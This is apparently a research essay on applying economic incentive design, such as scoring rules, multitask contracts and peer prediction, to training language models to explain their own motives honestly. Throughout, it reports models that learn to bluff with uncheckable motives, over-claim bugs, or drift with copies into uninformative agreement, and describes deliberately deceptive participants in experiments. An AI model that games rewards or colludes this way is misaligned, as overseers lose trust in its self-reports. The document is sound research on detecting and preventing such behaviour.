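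Shi and colleagues also find that preventing harmful actions with n forecasters may require roughly n times the total payment in the worst case. This matters much less in training, where, as Bergemann and colleagues note, a larger reward need not cost money. Boutilier notes that Shi and colleagues assume the forecasters care only about their payments. A model trained on several rewards could have both problems, because it could gain from sounding safe and from making its own behaviour more predictable.

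### Paying for the work of finding out

A forecaster with no reason to lie may still not bother to find out the answer. *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (Osband, 1989) studies a forecaster who can make a forecast more precise at a cost, when the person paying can verify neither the cost nor the precision. The payment then has to make both research and honesty worthwhile.

In an earlier example, removing a hint changed the model's answer with probability 0.8 in half of all cases and 0.2 in the other half. Suppose the model can find out which kind of case it faces by working through the question again without the hint. If it doesn't, its best forecast is 0.5, with an average quadratic score of 0.75. If it does, its average score rises to 0.84. If the developer also penalises long outputs, and the penalty for the extra reasoning is 0.12, the model gets a higher total reward by skipping the reasoning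 and forecasting 0.5. The extra reasoning raises the total reward only if the prediction score has a weight above 0.12 / 0.09, or about 1.33.

Some scores encourage investigation more than others. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the same investigation raises the average score from 0.5 to 0.8, a gain of 0.3 instead of 0.09, although both scores range from 0 to 1. So a score that can't teach a model to state its confidence accurately can still be better at getting it to investigate.

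This advantage depends on the baseline forecast. Suppose the model initially gives "no change" a probability of 0.8, and investigating would only move that to 0.95 or 0.65. Right-or-wrong scoring then gives no extra reward for investigating, because the model would predict "no change" either way, and the quadratic score adds only 0.02. A better score would give 0.25 for correctly predicting "no change" and 1 for correctly predicting a change, so that investigating raises the average from 0.20 to 0.29. Both predictions have the same expected score at the baseline forecast, so any new information helps the model choose between them. A developer could add a small quadratic score to keep some reward for accurate probabilities.

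A language model doesn't get tired or bored, so "effort" here means anything that another reward or limit discourages, such as extra reasoning. Unlike raising a person's pay, multiplying every reward by ten doesn't make a model try harder, and some training algorithms cancel the change completely by dividing rewards by their spread. Only a reward's weight relative to other rewards matters. Reinforcement learning can also reinforce only what the model sometimes does, so if the model never reworks a question without the hint, no bonus will teach it to. The developer would first have to provide examples, as Hase and Potts did by having a copy of the model rewrite its reasoning.

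Osband also found that competition between forecasters tends to be much more valuable than having them reveal their expertise through their choice of contract. Hudson's joint scoring, described earlier, also uses competition, but to stop forecasters from steering decisions.

### When the reward covers only part of the job

An explanation serves several purposes, and a prediction reward measures only one of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes the same difficulty in the debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to teach what was on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving test answers to geography students to get a better performance rating.

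Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when good measures of output exist and people respond strongly to bonuses. The bonus for a measured task should be weaker when the other tasks that compete for a person's attention are harder to measure.

Take an explanation with a limit of 100 words. Some of the words help a simulator predict the model's next answers, and the rest tell the reader something else that matters, such as what alcohol does when combined with a medicine. Suppose that x words on either subject are worth √x to the reader, so that the first few words on each are worth the most:

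| | Words that help prediction | Other useful words | Prediction reward | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| After training | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The prediction reward rises by about 40% while the explanation loses more than a quarter of its value. These figures are invented, but the trade-off follows from the word limit, because the model can add predictive words only by removing others.

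One remedy is to divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a company should put easily measured tasks in one job, with strong bonuses, and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A developer could similarly ask a model for two statements and apply the prediction reward to only one of them. The same weights would produce both statements, so the separation would be less complete than between two employees, but the developer could use two models.

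Teachers neglect some tasks because their time is limited. A model has no such limit across the whole of its training, so a quality that nobody rewards may survive because no reward discourages it. That quality is most at risk where it competes for space in the explanation, or where training on one kind of text changes how the model writes another. But the damage can be harder to undo in a model, which keeps its new habits after the reward is removed until further training changes them, whereas teachers can return to their old lessons as soon as a school abolishes test bonuses.

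Hase and Potts' training lowered accuracy on exam questions only slightly, which suggests that such training need not do much harm to other abilities. But exam accuracy is easy to measure, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument is about the qualities that no such test covers.

### Claims that no altered input can test

Some parts of an explanation make no difference to any forecast. Suppose a chatbot advises against a medicine and says it was concerned for the patient. It might instead have been trying to protect the company from blame. A developer could look for a question where the two motives would lead to different advice. If there is no such question, both explanations predict the same answers and receive the same prediction reward.

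The developer could give a fixed reward for any motive that sounds reasonable. Bottman and Oblomkov's results suggest how this might go wrong. If a claim that nobody checks earns b, and a checkable claim earns r with probability p, a model that compares the two will prefer the checkable claim only if p × r is greater than b. In their experiments, no model that started with p × r greater than b ended up bluffing. Most of the others did, apart from some close to the threshold. By analogy, suppose that "I followed the professor's hint" passes its test 60% of the time and earns 1 when it does, while "I wanted to be respectful" always earns 0.7. Training would probably favour the second kind of explanation.

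Rewarding checkable claims much more than uncheckable ones can also backfire. In the same study, two models judged whether computer programs were correct or buggy. An example on which a program failed could confirm the claim that it was buggy, while the claim that it was correct received a fixed reward without a check. When the average reward for trying to show a bug was three times the reward for the unchecked claim, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Similarly, a model rewarded far too much for naming a cue might start naming cues that had no influence.

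The order of training mattered too. On harder logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model with a large reward for honesty, then reduced the reward to slightly below the threshold. In three runs, the model stayed at least 67% honest. Models trained with the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest, and none ended above 47%. A standard economic model in which people respond only to their current reward would predict the same result in both cases.

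### Scoring one report against another

Economists can reward claims that nobody can check by comparing them with other people's claims. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) calls this peer prediction. Each person reports what they observed. The system uses this report to estimate the probability of another person's report, then scores that estimate with a proper scoring rule.

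Suppose two observers examine the chatbot's advice and each reports whether its motive was "concern" or "blame". The two motives are equally likely beforehand, and each observer independently identifies the right one 80% of the time. An observer who sees concern should expect the other to see it too with probability

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

An observer who sees blame should put this probability at 0.32. The system therefore treats a report of "concern" as a forecast of 0.68 that the other observer will report concern, and a report of "blame" as a forecast of 0.32. If the other observer is honest, an observer earns an average quadratic score of 0.78 by reporting honestly and 0.65 by lying. Neither observer can gain by being the only one to lie, so honesty is an equilibrium.

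But honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. If both observers always report concern, whatever they see, each scores 1 − (1 − 0.68)² = 0.90. That is more than they would score by reporting honestly, and an observer who switched to "blame" would score only 0.54. This equilibrium is uninformative because the reports match perfectly but contain no information about the motive. It is a particular worry for self-explanations, because "I was concerned for the patient" is an obvious answer for models to converge on.

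The method also requires the designer to know the probabilities in the example. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) removes this requirement by asking each person for their own answer and how common they expect each answer to be. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. For example, if 30% of people report "blame" but the typical prediction was 20%, that answer scores log₂(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.58 bits. If 70% report "concern" and the typical prediction was 80%, that answer scores −0.19 bits. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

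Prelec's truth serum assumes that people treat their own opinion as some evidence about everyone else's. Someone who sees blame will therefore expect it to be more common than other people think. They will expect to score well by reporting it, even if they think they're in the minority, so the method doesn't favour the majority answer.

It also has uninformative equilibria. If everyone tosses a coin to choose an answer and predicts an even split, each answer is as common as predicted and scores zero. In a large group, nobody can do better by changing only their own report. Honest reports score higher on average, which gives a group a reason to prefer them. But if everyone swapped the words "concern" and "blame", they would score as high as they would with honest reports.

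### Peer prediction with language models

Both methods were designed for short answers, but self-explanations are usually sentences or paragraphs. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues, extends peer prediction to written reports such as peer reviews, using language models to process the text.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to train a language model. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer with and without seeing another's. The second model's reward is

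log P(first answer | second answer) − log P(first answer)

This is the same kind of gain over a baseline that a prediction reward uses, but here the expert predicts another participant's answer to the same question instead of the same model's answer to an altered question.

In the main experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which had instructions to deceive, and the expert was about 60 times smaller. The researchers first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate, and then on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer prediction scores. The second stage recovered most of the lost accuracy without using any correct answers. It also worked better than having a judge model rate the answers, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

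Small experts often worked better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out the answer alone, while a weak one depends on the participants and is more affected by whether they are honest. The scores' correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Claims about motives may be closer to the humanities than to mathematics, because they rarely involve a chain of reasoning that another model could reproduce.

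*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a related score without any training. One model generates answers and several others evaluate them. Each evaluator is rewarded for how informative its reports are about the other evaluators' reports. The evaluators come from different base models, so they are less likely to share errors. Neither of these experiments tested self-explanations, and nobody seems to have used peer prediction to train self-explanations.

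### Why copies make poor witnesses

The simplest way to get a second report on a model's motives would be to put the same question to a copy of the model, whose answer would differ from the first only through random sampling. If the model has learned from human writing that a careful adviser is concerned for the patient, both copies will tend to report concern, whatever produced the advice. The second report would add nothing for an expert that already knew the model's habits, though a weaker expert would learn from it what the model tends to say, which need not be true.

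Training copies together also undermines the argument for honesty. In an equilibrium, no participant can gain by changing its reports while the others keep theirs the same. But if the participants share weights, an update that makes one of them report concern more often does the same to all of them. In the example with two observers, they could drift together from honest reports, which score 0.78, to the uninformative equilibrium, which scores 0.90. Qiu and colleagues' score is less vulnerable to this drift, because an answer that every participant always gives soon adds nothing to the expert's forecast. But it can still reward errors that the copies share and the expert doesn't expect.

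In their experiments with groups of four and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest participants scored better when one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive ones scored better when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest participants usually still scored better. Tests with models from different families showed similar trends, so the method doesn't depend only on similar models agreeing. The researchers acknowledge that their proofs don't cover participants who deceive together.

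In training, a larger reward can't make up for uninformative observers. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large peer score can outweigh any private interest, provided that participants with different information expect different reports from the others. In the example, lying lowers the average score by 0.13. If claiming concern earned an extra 0.5 from a safety judge, the peer score would need a weight of about 3.9 to keep the observers honest. If they could identify the motive only 51% of the time, the required weight would be about 3 million. The designer in the proof can simply raise the reward that far, but in training, random variation in the score would hide the tiny advantage of honesty.

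Using different models as witnesses makes their errors more independent, but they may have less information about the motive. An outside model receives only the chatbot's text, so it may be no better than a human reader at telling concern from fear of blame. A copy would be a better witness if it had privileged access to the original's motives, but the evidence for privileged access described earlier is mixed and concerns how answers change, not motives.

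A measurement from inside the model could provide more independent evidence, because it doesn't rely on what the model writes. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to one model's internal activations before the training that taught it to bluff. After that training, the classifier could still detect whether the conclusion followed. They could fit the classifier because they knew the right answer to every puzzle. A developer would have no such answers for a motive that no altered input can isolate.
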